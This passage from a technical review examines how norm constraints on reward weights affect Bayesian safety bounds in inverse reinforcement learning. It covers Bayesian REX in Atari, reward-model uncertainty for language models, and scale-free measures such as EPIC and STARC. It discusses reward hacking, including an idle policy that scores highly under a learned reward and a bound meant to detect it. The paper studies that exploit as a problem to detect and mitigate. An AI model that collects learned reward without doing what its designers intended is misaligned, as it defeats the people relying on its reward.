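The ranking of policies can change too. In the example with policies A and B, the posterior gives probability 0.6 to (1, 0) and 0.4 to (0, 1). A loses 1.2 with probability 0.4, so its 0.95-quantile loss is 1.2. B loses 1 with probability 0.6, so its 0.95-quantile loss is 1.0. A cautious engineer would choose B, although A has the lower expected loss.

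Now suppose the analyst measures feature 2 in units twice as large, which halves its values. B's feature expectations become (0, 0.6). The analyst still writes the two hypotheses as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same probabilities.

| Units of feature 2 | 0.95-quantile loss of A | 0.95-quantile loss of B | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 1.0 | B |
| Numbers halved | 0.6 | 1.0 | A |

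The posterior mean is also sensitive to units, but a change in probability can offset a change in length. This is mostly not possible with a high quantile. If the two weight vectors have lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and each hypothesis has a probability above 0.05, the 0.95-quantile losses in the original units are 1.2ℓ₂ for A and ℓ₁ for B. Even if the probability of (1, 0) rose to 0.9, the engineer would still choose B in the original units and A in the new ones. The choice would depend entirely on the relative lengths of the two vectors, which the analyst set by requiring both to have norm 1.

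In the driving experiment, the bounds for the safe driver and the one who ignores other cars are 0.85 and 1.09, a ratio of about 1.3. The corresponding ratio for A and B is 1.2. Brown and Niekum coded lanes and collisions as 0 or 1 and did not test whether the ranking would hold under a different coding.

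## Lower bounds on return under unit L2 norm and learned features

Brown and Niekum's loss bound requires the value of the optimal policy for every sampled reward, which is impractical to compute in an Atari game. In 2020, Brown and colleagues therefore used Bayesian REX to compute a lower bound on a policy's return, which doesn't require finding any optimal policies.

### How Bayesian REX computes the bound

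The aim is a number that the policy's return under the true reward exceeds with posterior probability of at least 95%.

1. Run the policy 100 times and add up the 64 features over all the steps of each run, without discounting. The average of the 100 totals estimates the feature expectations μ(π).
2. Write the sampled weight vectors, each with ‖w‖₂ = 1, as the rows of a matrix W, and compute Wμ(π). Each entry is the policy's return under one sampled reward.
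3. Sort the entries and take the 5th percentile.

Only the first step requires running the game. The third step returns the plain percentile, without the margin for sampling error that Brown and Niekum included in their loss bound. The result also does not account for any error in μ(π) from using only 100 runs.

A bound on return can lead to different conclusions from a bound on loss. In the example with policies A and B, the 0.95-quantile losses were 1.2 and 1.0, which favored B. The 5th-percentile return is 0 for both, because each policy collects nothing under one of the two rewards. A low return may also mean that no policy can do well under a given reward. Policy loss accounts for this by comparing each policy with the best one for that reward.

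### Comparing policies within one feature map

Brown and colleagues fix the L2 norm to compare policies on a common scale. Policies share that scale if they use the same features and sampled rewards. Doubling every feature and halving β leaves the posterior over w unchanged. It also doubles every entry of Wμ(π), and therefore every bound, but keeps the policies in the same order.

The bounds therefore have no meaning outside that feature map. The weakest trained Enduro policy scores 7 points and has a bound of 48.2, while a Beam Rider policy that scores 2,587 points has a bound of 31.5. In their 2019 workshop paper, Brown and Niekum used unit L1 norm and 65 features trained only on rankings, and a Beam Rider policy with almost the same score, 2,619, had a bound of 9.6. The norm alone could account for a difference of this size, but the features changed as well. Brown and Niekum note in the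 workshop paper that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies.

The Atari experiments also can't test whether the bound holds with 95% probability. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, the true weights were known, so the researchers could count how often the bound held. In Atari, nobody knows which weights on the 64 learned features, if any, reproduce the game score. The experiments can only show whether the bound ranks policies correctly.

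### The policy that does nothing

The researchers trained an agent on the true score of Beam Rider and saved it at four stages, giving policies A to D. Better policies also survived longer, so a reward that only gave a small amount for every step could appear correct. To test for this, they added an idle policy that never acts and scores nothing, but stays alive until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps.

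| Policy | Game score | Steps | Mean return | 5th percentile | Mean per 1,000 steps | 5th percentile per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| B | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| C | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 1.0 | −15.6 |

Ranking these policies by mean return puts the idle one first. Ranking them by the 5th percentile puts it last and orders the other four correctly. Brown and colleagues suggest that such bounds may help detect reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high learned reward without doing what the designers wanted.

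The last two columns are divided by the average number of steps, to separate two causes of the very low bound, the reward per step and the number of steps. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, the reward for one step can't exceed ‖φ(s)‖₂, but the constraint doesn't limit the number of steps. The return is the average reward per step multiplied by the length T, and T is the same for every sampled reward. The bound is therefore exactly T times the 5th percentile of the average reward per step.

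For the idle policy, the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile is 1,659.6, which is 64 times the gap for D. Its episodes are 34 times as long as D's, but its gap per step is only 1.9 times as large, so most of the size of its 5th percentile, −1,557.1, comes from the emulator's time limit. The minus sign comes from the sampled rewards, and the idle policy still ranks last after dividing by episode length.

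Length also explains most of D's lead over C, since D's bound is about 27% higher and D survives 24% longer. This is not a problem in Beam Rider, where surviving longer usually means playing better.

### When a longer episode raises the bound

A longer episode lowers the bound if the 5th percentile per step is negative and raises it if the percentile is positive. The latter happened in Seaquest, where an engineer relying on the bound would have chosen the idle policy, which had a bound of 842.5 and a score of 0. The four trained policies had bounds between 10.8 and 25.4 and scores of up to 888.

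Dividing by length puts the idle policy last, with a bound of 8.4 per 1,000 steps, compared with 10.0 to 11.3 for the trained policies. But its mean return per 1,000 steps is 24.7, about the same as for C and D, so playing and waiting were hardly distinguishable under the posterior. When the researchers added one 3,000-step stretch of idling as a ranked demonstration and sampled again, the idle policy's bound fell to −578.2.

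In Enduro, the idle policy and the weakest trained policy both had episodes of about 3,322 steps. Their bounds were −31.7 and 48.2, so the difference came from the rewards rather than episode length.

Average reward per step is useful for this kind of diagnosis, but it would often be a poor objective because it could favor an agent that scores quickly and then dies over one that keeps playing well.

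### A good Breakout policy with a bad bound

In Breakout, the researchers also evaluated the agent trained on the MAP reward. It scored 401, about ten times D's score. The idle policy never releases the ball, and the researchers stopped it after 7,000 steps. They computed the bounds from the original 12 demonstrations, then added one trajectory from the MAP policy, ranked above the others, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them.

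| Policy | Game score | Steps | Mean, 12 trajectories | 5th percentile, 12 trajectories | Mean, 14 trajectories | 5th percentile, 14 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
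| Idle | 0.0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

With 12 demonstrations, the best policy had by far the worst bound. Brown and colleagues point out that the best demonstration scored only 32 and that no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings therefore couldn't rule out that a player should hit only the lower layers. The low bound was a reasonable warning about unfamiliar behavior, but an engineer who acted on it would have rejected the best policy. Episode length explains only part of the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile. That gap is 61 times as large for the MAP policy as for D, because the episodes are 8.6 times as long and the gap per step is 7 times as large.

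The idle policy's bound of 1.0 also depends on when the researchers stopped it. If its average features had stayed the same up to the emulator's limit, the bound would have been about 14, higher than those of all four trained policies.

Adding the two trajectories raised the MAP policy's bound to 289.1 and made the idle policy's negative. This shows that a few well-chosen rankings can correct a bound. It is weak evidence about new policies, because the added trajectories came from the same two policies that the researchers then evaluated. At β = 1, a return gap of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a single comparison between long trajectories can act almost as a hard constraint. (The idle policy's negative mean also suggests that the researchers didn't apply the nonnegative-return prior to the new worst trajectory, as that would have kept its return at or above zero.)

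In the workshop version, Brown and Niekum evaluated a MAP policy that scored 420 in Breakout and had a positive bound of 75.7. The change of sign between the two papers must come from the features, the posterior over directions or the policies. The switch from L1 to L2 norm can't explain it by itself, because rescaling a sampled reward multiplies its return by a positive number and so doesn't change the share of sampled rewards with negative returns.

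### Tests with equal lengths

One of the researchers also played three games in deliberately good and bad ways. In Beam Rider, the bounds ranked four 1,000-step demonstrations in the same order as their scores. In one of these demonstrations, the player moved and fired but avoided hitting enemies. The bounds also ranked four Enduro demonstrations of equal length in a sensible order.

The bounds were less successful in Space Invaders because the demonstrations varied in length. A player who hid behind a barrier scored 0 but survived for 938 steps, and had a bound of 39.0. A player who shot only two columns of aliens scored 315 in 728 steps, and had a bound of 25.9. When the researchers used only the first 600 steps of each demonstration, the three highest-scoring demonstrations had the three highest bounds.

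Equal lengths do not remove every error. In another Beam Rider test, the researchers compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies.

| Policy | Game score | Mean return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 649 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Moves back and forth between the enemies' firing lanes | 2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The bound correctly ranks the evasive policy last, but the MAP policy's bound is almost twice that of a policy with three times its score. This is probably because the MAP policy was trained on a reward from this posterior. If the sampled rewards all overvalue some feature, training will exploit that error, and the 5th percentile will rise along with the mean. A low percentile protects against disagreement among the sampled rewards, but not against an error they all share.

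In the workshop results, the bound also ranks two Beam Rider policies in the wrong order. The policy trained on the mean reward had a bound of 61.2 and scored 879, while policy D had a bound of 9.6 and scored 2,619. Episode length does not explain the reversal, because the first policy's bound is still higher per 1,000 steps (7.4 versus 3.2).

### What the bound assumes

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the Markov chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate. The bounds also depend on β, which they set to 1.

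A missing feature is the most serious problem. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + uψ(s), where the network does not represent ψ. The policy's true return is then

w·μ(π) + uΨ(π),

where Ψ(π) is the expected total of ψ. The unit norm applies only to w, so it places no limit on the second term. Two policies that differ only in ψ have the same μ(π) and therefore the same bound, even if one of them does something disastrous. Drawing more samples would not reveal this. The researchers leave the detection of missing features to future work.

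Inspecting the features is also difficult. When the researchers reconstructed Space Invaders images from the 64 features, the enemy ships were visible but the player's ship seemed to be absent. They think the features probably still contain information about the player's ship.

The mixing assumption is hard to meet because each proposal turns the weight vector by only about 2.3 degrees in most games. On a flat posterior where the chain accepts every proposal, its correlation with its starting point falls by about 0.08% per step. A run of 195,000 steps would then estimate a policy's mean return about as precisely as 77 independent draws, of which only about four would fall below the 5th percentile. A real posterior is narrower, so the chain needs fewer steps to cross it, but the chain also rejects some proposals. The workshop paper plots three of the 65 weights for Breakout, which appear to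 mix well, but these plots can't establish that the lower tail of the return is accurate.

The preferences were accurate because they came from the true game score. People would rank some trajectories wrongly, and with trajectories this long, a single wrong ranking can leave the correct reward with almost no posterior probability, even at β = 1. The remaining rewards may still agree closely with one another.

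### Last-layer posteriors in language models

In reward models for language models, the final linear layer, called the head, scores a response y to a prompt x as w·h(x, y) + b, where h contains the network's final features. The head usually scores the complete response once, so its features don't add up over thousands of steps as they do in Atari.

Recent Bayesian treatments of the head generally let the data influence its norm. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, includes a head with a zero-mean Gaussian prior, which discourages long weight vectors without fixing their length. The method uses a Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centered on the MAP weights m. Its covariance H⁻¹ depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. Since the Bradley-Terry model has no separate β here, the size of a reward difference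 predicts how often annotators will choose the higher-reward response, and researchers can check this prediction.

The lower bound for a response is its mean reward minus a chosen multiple of √(hᵀH⁻¹h). Replacing h by a policy's average features μ(π) would give a counterpart of the Bayesian REX bound:

m·μ(π) + b − 1.645√(μ(π)ᵀH⁻¹μ(π)).

This formula needs no Markov chain, but *RewardUQ* evaluates the bounds on individual responses, not on policies. The Bayesian head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings. It worked much better on features from a network already trained as a reward model than on those from a general-purpose one, so feature quality matters here too. The calibration error of the bounds was below 0.01, but this measure penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so very wide ones would also score well.

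Other papers use reward uncertainty for different purposes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) chooses which questions to ask annotators by applying a Laplace approximation to a head with about 512 parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses confidence bounds instead of a posterior. It picks the candidate response with the highest lower bound on reward and proves a high-probability limit on how far this choice falls short of the best one.

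*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward for training, which equals μ − σ²/(2β) when the posterior for a response's reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original language model, not the inverse temperature. Multiplying all rewards by c > 1 multiplies μ by c and σ² by c², so the method becomes more cautious unless β is also multiplied by c. The penalty strength therefore sets the reward scale, as the unit norm does in Bayesian REX.

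An L2 ball does appear in recent work, but around the learned weights instead of the origin. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every head within L2 distance ε of the learned one. By the dual-norm argument, the lowest expected reward a policy can have under any of these heads is

E[w·h + b] − ε‖E[h]‖₂.

This is a worst-case bound with no posterior probability attached. Ono and colleagues argue against training on it, because the penalty does not distinguish responses with reliable scores from those with unreliable ones. Instead, they consider each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the responses sampled for the same prompt. They compute the smallest change to the head that would reverse the advantage's sign:

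|advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖₂,

where h̄ is the average feature vector of those responses. Training then gives less weight to responses whose advantage a small change could reverse, and may even reverse their effect. The method sets ε to a quantile of these distances in each batch, so multiplying the whole head by a positive constant makes no difference to the weighting.

In a summarization task with a small Pythia model, a separate reward model preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after standard training. The method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. The paper does not compute a high-confidence bound on the trained models' performance.

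## Performance measures that do not depend on the norm

A loss bound of 0.94 or a return bound of 31.5 depends partly on the length that the norm constraint gives each sampled reward weight vector. Some statements about a policy depend only on the direction of each vector.

### Multiplying each sampled reward by its own constant

A statement does not depend on the norm if multiplying each sampled weight vector w_i by its own positive constant c_i cannot change it. Switching from unit L1 norm to unit L2 norm multiplies each w_i by c_i = 1/‖w_i‖₂. Changing the features' units has the same effect if the analyst converts the weights and then rescales each vector to norm 1.

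Policy A beats policy B under w_i if w_i·(μ(A) − μ(B)) > 0. Multiplying w_i by a positive c_i doesn't change that sign, so the posterior probability that A beats B stays the same, as does the probability that a given policy is optimal. It does multiply returns and losses by c_i, so their averages and quantiles can change, and so can the ranking of two policies based on them.

The table shows how the A and B example changes when the analyst doubles or halves the values of feature 2, rescales both vectors to norm 1 again, and keeps their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Normalized loss here is the loss divided by the gap between the best and worst policies under the same reward.

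| Measure (A, then B) | Original units | Feature 2 doubled | Feature 2 halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being better | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Expected normalized loss | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Expected return | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.96 | 0.60, 0.24 |
| 0.95-quantile loss | 1.2, 1.0 | 2.4, 1.0 | 0.6, 1.0 |

The probability of being better is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but it does not reflect how much better or worse an option is. A's probability would still be 0.6 even if A were only slightly better under the first reward and much worse under the second.

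The probability that one policy beats another can also fail to rank more than two policies. Take three policies with feature expectations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three equally probable weight vectors in the directions (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with sampled rewards in place of voters.

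A measure that doesn't depend on c_i can still depend on a constant added to the reward. In a process that never ends, adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can change whether a return is above zero. The difference between two policies' returns avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

### Keeping the posterior or rerunning the inference

The table keeps the posterior probabilities fixed. If the analyst reruns the inference under the new norm, the probabilities can change, and so can every measure computed from them.

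In the earlier example, the annotator's ten answers all fit (1, 0) by small margins, and nine of them fit (0, 1). Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possible directions and that they have equal prior probability. With β = 1, the posterior probability of (1, 0), and therefore the probability that A beats B, is 0.47. If the analyst multiplies the first feature by 10, requires norm 1 again and reruns the inference with the same answers and β, this probability becomes 0.99. It would have stayed at 0.47 if the analyst had kept the first posterior and changed only the units.

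The choice of norm can still affect the result of a scale-free measure through the likelihood, because a longer weight vector implies more reliable choices. An analyst who reports such a measure should therefore rerun the inference under a few norms, units and values of β to see whether the result changes.

The evaluated policy can also depend on the norm. Ghosal and colleagues score reward inference by normalized regret, but they compute it for the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean, and the direction of that mean depends on the norms of the sampled rewards.

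### Loss as a fraction of the gap to a random policy

Trinh and colleagues require weights with an L2 norm of 1 but express the loss of a policy π as

(V* − V(π)) / (V* − V(random)),

where V* is the value of the best policy and the random policy picks every action with equal probability. All three values use the same reward. A result of 0 means that π is optimal, 1 means that it is no better than acting at random, and anything above 1 means that it is worse than random.

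If the process never ends and the reward R becomes aR + b, with a > 0, every value V becomes aV + b/(1 − γ). The constant cancels in both differences, and a cancels in the ratio. Adding a term of the form γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward also leaves the ratio unchanged. In the block world, adding 1 to every weight and renormalizing shrank every policy loss, but it would have left the normalized loss unchanged.

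A person can then set a threshold such as 0.1, meaning that the robot's policy loses at most a tenth of the performance gap between the best policy and a random one.

1. Receive a new demonstration and sample rewards from the updated posterior.
2. Find the optimal policy for the MAP reward. This is the policy the robot would use.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the normalized loss of that policy.
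4. Take a 95% confidence limit on the 0.95-quantile of these losses, as in Brown and Niekum's bound on raw loss.
5. Stop if the limit is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

The robot repeats the check after every demonstration and stops the first time the limit is low enough. The confidence level applies to only one check, but repeating the check makes it more likely that sampling error will produce a limit that is too low.

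### When a robot has seen enough

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in a grid world, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task in which a robot avoids lava on the way to a goal. A demonstration was a single optimal action in the first two and a whole optimal trajectory in the last two. They compared the rule with two simpler ones. The convergence rule stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the validation rule stops when the policy reproduces demonstrations the robot has set aside.

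Each rule's F1 score is 1 if the robot always stops when its policy is good enough and only then, and it falls with both premature stops and unnecessary requests for demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the normalized-loss rule scored near 1.00 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule, though the difference in their F1 scores was not statistically significant. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the normalized-loss rule but had a much lower F1. In the lander and lava tasks, the normalized-loss rule needed the fewest demonstrations.

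Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the simulated demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of premature stops rose faster than the error rate, passing 5% when around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught a simulated robot, with a threshold of 0.3. In the driving task, they wrote their own weights, for example 1, 2 and 3 for the three lanes, −10 for a collision and −5 for dirt. The researchers rescaled each set of weights to L2 norm 1. Afterwards, each person rated the robot's policy from 1 to 5.

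| | Normalized loss | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. About 14% of participants' demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, so the rule worked despite some human error.

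The paper also compares the rule with the demonstration counts in Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's theorems, but it confuses two units of loss. For a threshold of 0.1, it gives 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 demonstrations, which are the results of the two formulas with k = 4, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. However, ε is a raw loss in the theorems, while the threshold is a fraction of a gap. Under Abbeel and Ng's assumptions, the gap could be as large as 20. A normalized loss of 0.1 would then be a raw loss of 2, and their formula would give about 4,060 demonstrations. That is still far more than anyone would want to provide, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

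Trinh and colleagues also tried the earlier risk-aware method of asking about the state with the highest value-at-risk, which reduced the share of states needed by about 13%. They use raw loss here because, they say, the robot is only comparing states. That works for a single reward, but when there are several, normalizing divides each loss by a different gap, so skipping it can change which state is chosen. Suppose the robot would lose 1 in one state under a reward whose gap is 10, and 0.8 in another state under a reward whose gap is 1. If both rewards have a probability above 0.05 and no other losses matter, the robot picks the first state using raw loss and the second using normalized loss (0.1 against 0.8).

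### What the denominator does

The gap between the best policy and the random one is zero only if every policy is equally good, because a random policy can't be optimal unless every action it might take is optimal. But the gap can be small. Suppose that, under one sampled reward, the best policy has a value of 1.00, the random one 0.99 and the robot's 0.97. The raw loss is 0.03, and dividing it by the gap of 0.01 gives a normalized loss of 3. If such rewards make up more than 5% of the posterior, the robot will keep requesting demonstrations, perhaps about something its user hardly cares about.

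A large gap has the opposite effect. In Neu and Szepesvári's sailing task, heading into the wind has a weight of −100,000. If a random policy does this once on average, the gap is around 100,000, and a policy that falls 100 points short of the best has a normalized loss of about 0.001. Nearly any policy that avoids heading into the wind would pass a threshold of 0.1, even if it sails badly in other respects.

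Using the worst policy as the baseline keeps the result between 0 and 1, but finding that policy means solving another planning problem for each reward. The result also depends on policies that nobody would choose. Adding a third policy with feature expectations (−3, 0) to the A and B example would illustrate this.

| Available policies | Gap under (1, 0) | Gap under (0, 1) | Expected normalized loss of A | Expected normalized loss of B |
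|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A, B and the third policy | 4 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The third policy is never better than A, but adding it makes B the better choice. It quadruples the gap under (1, 0), which makes B's loss there look four times smaller.

The expected normalized loss also fixes how much a loss under one hypothesis counts relative to a loss under another. Minimizing the average of (V* − w·μ(π))/g(w), where g(w) is the gap between the best policy and the baseline under w, is the same as maximizing E[w/g(w)]·μ(π). The policy that does this is therefore optimal for an average of weight vectors, each scaled to make its gap 1 rather than its norm 1. This scaling doesn't depend on how someone coded the features, but it still assumes that the gap matters equally under every hypothesis.

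The same difficulty can arise within one person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models someone who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family members. Each priority is a ranking of the possible rules, represented by a utility function. Dividing each utility by its range would put all the priorities on a scale from 0 to 1, but a ranking gives no reason to treat those ranges as equally important. Flanigan and Si keep the priorities separate and allow them to conflict. When their simulated people resolved such conflicts in ways the learner didn't account for, its accuracy fell sharply on some measures and only modestly on others, so a single normalized number could have hidden the problem.

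### Ratios of returns

Dividing one return by another is riskier than dividing one difference by another. Trinh and colleagues offer a second stopping rule for cases where a safe policy already exists, based on the percentage improvement

(V(π) − V(baseline)) / V(baseline).

In their tests, F1 was between 0.95 and 1.00 for required improvements of 20%, 40% and 60%. The percentage improvement doesn't depend on the norm, but it changes if a constant is added to every return. An improvement from 10 to 12 is 20%, but after adding 90 to every return it is 2%. If the baseline is worth −10 and the new policy −5, the formula gives −50%, although the new policy is better.

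In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues reimplemented a method from *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) for choosing which questions to ask a person. The original method looks for two plausible rewards where the optimal policy for each does badly under the other, and it measures how badly by 1 minus a ratio of returns. Lindner and colleagues point out that this ratio is meaningful only if all rewards are positive. Not all rewards were positive in their experiments, so they used the difference in returns instead, as the method's creators suggested.

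The difference fixes the sign problem but brings back the dependence on scale. In their driving task, the candidate weight vectors are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and vary in length, so longer ones have more influence on the choice of question. Dividing each difference by that reward's gap would avoid both problems. Lindner and colleagues use a similar normalization to report results for simulated walking robots and related control tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. If that trained policy is optimal, the score is 100 × (1 − normalized loss).

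### Cosine similarity between weight vectors

Researchers who simulate a person know the true weights and can compare the learned weights with them directly. A common measure is cosine similarity, often called alignment, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Bıyık and Sadigh report this measure.

The cosine between two weight vectors depends on the features' units. A reward that weights two features equally, (1, 1), and one that values only the first, (1, 0), have a cosine of 0.71. If a change of units makes the first feature's values 10 times larger, the equivalent weights are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 0), with a cosine of 0.10. If it makes the values 10 times smaller, the cosine is 0.995. The two rewards and the behavior they imply are the same in all three cases.

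The cosine does limit the loss, but only in raw units. Let w be the true weights and v the estimate, both with L2 norm 1, and let x be the feature expectations of the best policy for w minus those of the best policy for v. Since the second policy is optimal for v, v·x ≤ 0. Its loss under the true weights is therefore

w·x ≤ (w − v)·x ≤ ‖w − v‖₂ ‖x‖₂ = √(2(1 − cos)) · ‖x‖₂.

At a cosine of 0.98, the loss is at most a fifth of the distance between the two policies' feature expectations. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any cosine below 1. The two results are compatible because the second holds only when feature totals can grow without limit.

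Even with limited totals, an estimate with a high cosine similarity to the true weights can lead to the wrong choice. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.96. Policy A is worth 0.80 under the true weights and policy B is worth 0.72, but B is worth more under the estimate. Choosing B gives a raw loss of only 0.08, but the normalized loss is 1 because B is the worse of the two available policies.

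In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a vehicle trades off path length against jerky motion. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine of 0.98 with them. On one route, using the first estimate lowers the reward by 0.08 and using the second lowers it by 0.52. On another, the first lowers it by 0.17 and the second doesn't lower it at all.

They then measured how often this happens in three tasks: a vehicle driving past people, a car on a highway and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random weight vectors, treated some as true users' weights and all of them as estimates, and compared the cosine with the relative reward. The relative reward is the reward that the estimate's best trajectory earns, divided by the highest possible reward. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, and for individual users and routes it ranged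 from −0.39 to 0.96. In some cases, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the possible reward, after rescaling.

All the weights were between 0 and 1, so two random vectors have a cosine of around 0.75. A correlation over such a narrow range is bound to be weaker than one over the full range from −1 to 1, but the finding is still relevant because researchers usually compare learning methods in this range. Relative reward also had a weakness, since its average correlation between one route or scene and another was only 0.44 for the vehicle and 0.48 for the car, though it was 0.80 for the robot arm.

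Comparisons of learning methods show the same mismatch. In the driving task of *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, a method that reduces uncertainty about the weights found weights closer to the true ones, but the resulting behavior was no better. Lindner and colleagues' method asks only about things on which plausible policies differ. If every plausible policy collects the cherry, the method doesn't ask how much the person likes cherries, because the answer wouldn't help the robot choose between policies. In a task where a simulated swimming robot had to stop at a point in a corridor, the method's regret after 20 questions was 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions, though the weights it learned were not necessarily more accurate overall.

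### Comparing rewards with EPIC

A reward distance compares what two rewards assign to transitions between states, so it doesn't depend on how the features divide up the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential shaping, the terms of the form γF(s′) − F(s) that leave the ranking of policies intact, by replacing R with

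C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are a random state, another random state and a random action. Adding γF(s′) − F(s) to R changes the first term and the expectation by opposite amounts, so C(R) stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

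Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states this for any real constant, but a negative one would reverse the correlation.) For linear rewards with weights w and v,

ρ = wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw · vᵀCv),

where C is now the covariance matrix of the features after the same adjustment. This is the cosine between the weight vectors after whitening the features, so it depends on the reference data instead of the units.

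Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how much the data can matter. In a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, which it rewards more than the goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

| Reward | Distance, random behavior | Distance, mix of random and expert behavior | Return of trained policy |
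|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random behavior rarely reaches the spot, so on those data Mirage looks closest to the truth. The mixed data expose it.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. With R as the true reward and D as the EPIC distance, the loss is at most

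16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where K is smaller when the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. D has no units, but ‖R‖₂ does, so the limit is in raw reward units again. Adding 100 to the reward in every state leaves the loss and D unchanged but makes ‖R‖₂, and with it the limit, much larger.

### STARC and the norm that remains

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) replaces that limit with one on range-normalized loss. Computing a STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance takes three steps.

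1. Remove potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves its expected value unchanged.
2. Divide the result by a norm.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardized rewards.

One way to do the first step is to pick a reference policy, such as the uniformly random one, and replace each reward by E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s), where V is that policy's value function. The new reward is the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the reference policy than to follow that policy from the start.

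In the block world, dividing by the L1 norm before removing the added constant gave two equivalent rewards different sizes. Removing the constant first makes the rewards equal up to a positive factor, and dividing each by its norm then makes them identical, whichever norm is used.

Suppose an engineer switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as high under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss under the first reward is at most U·d times the gap between that reward's best and worst policy scores, where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. They also prove that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least L·d times the gap, for another constant L. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the gap. EPIC has neither guarantee, but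 unlike STARC, it doesn't require the transition probabilities or samples from them.

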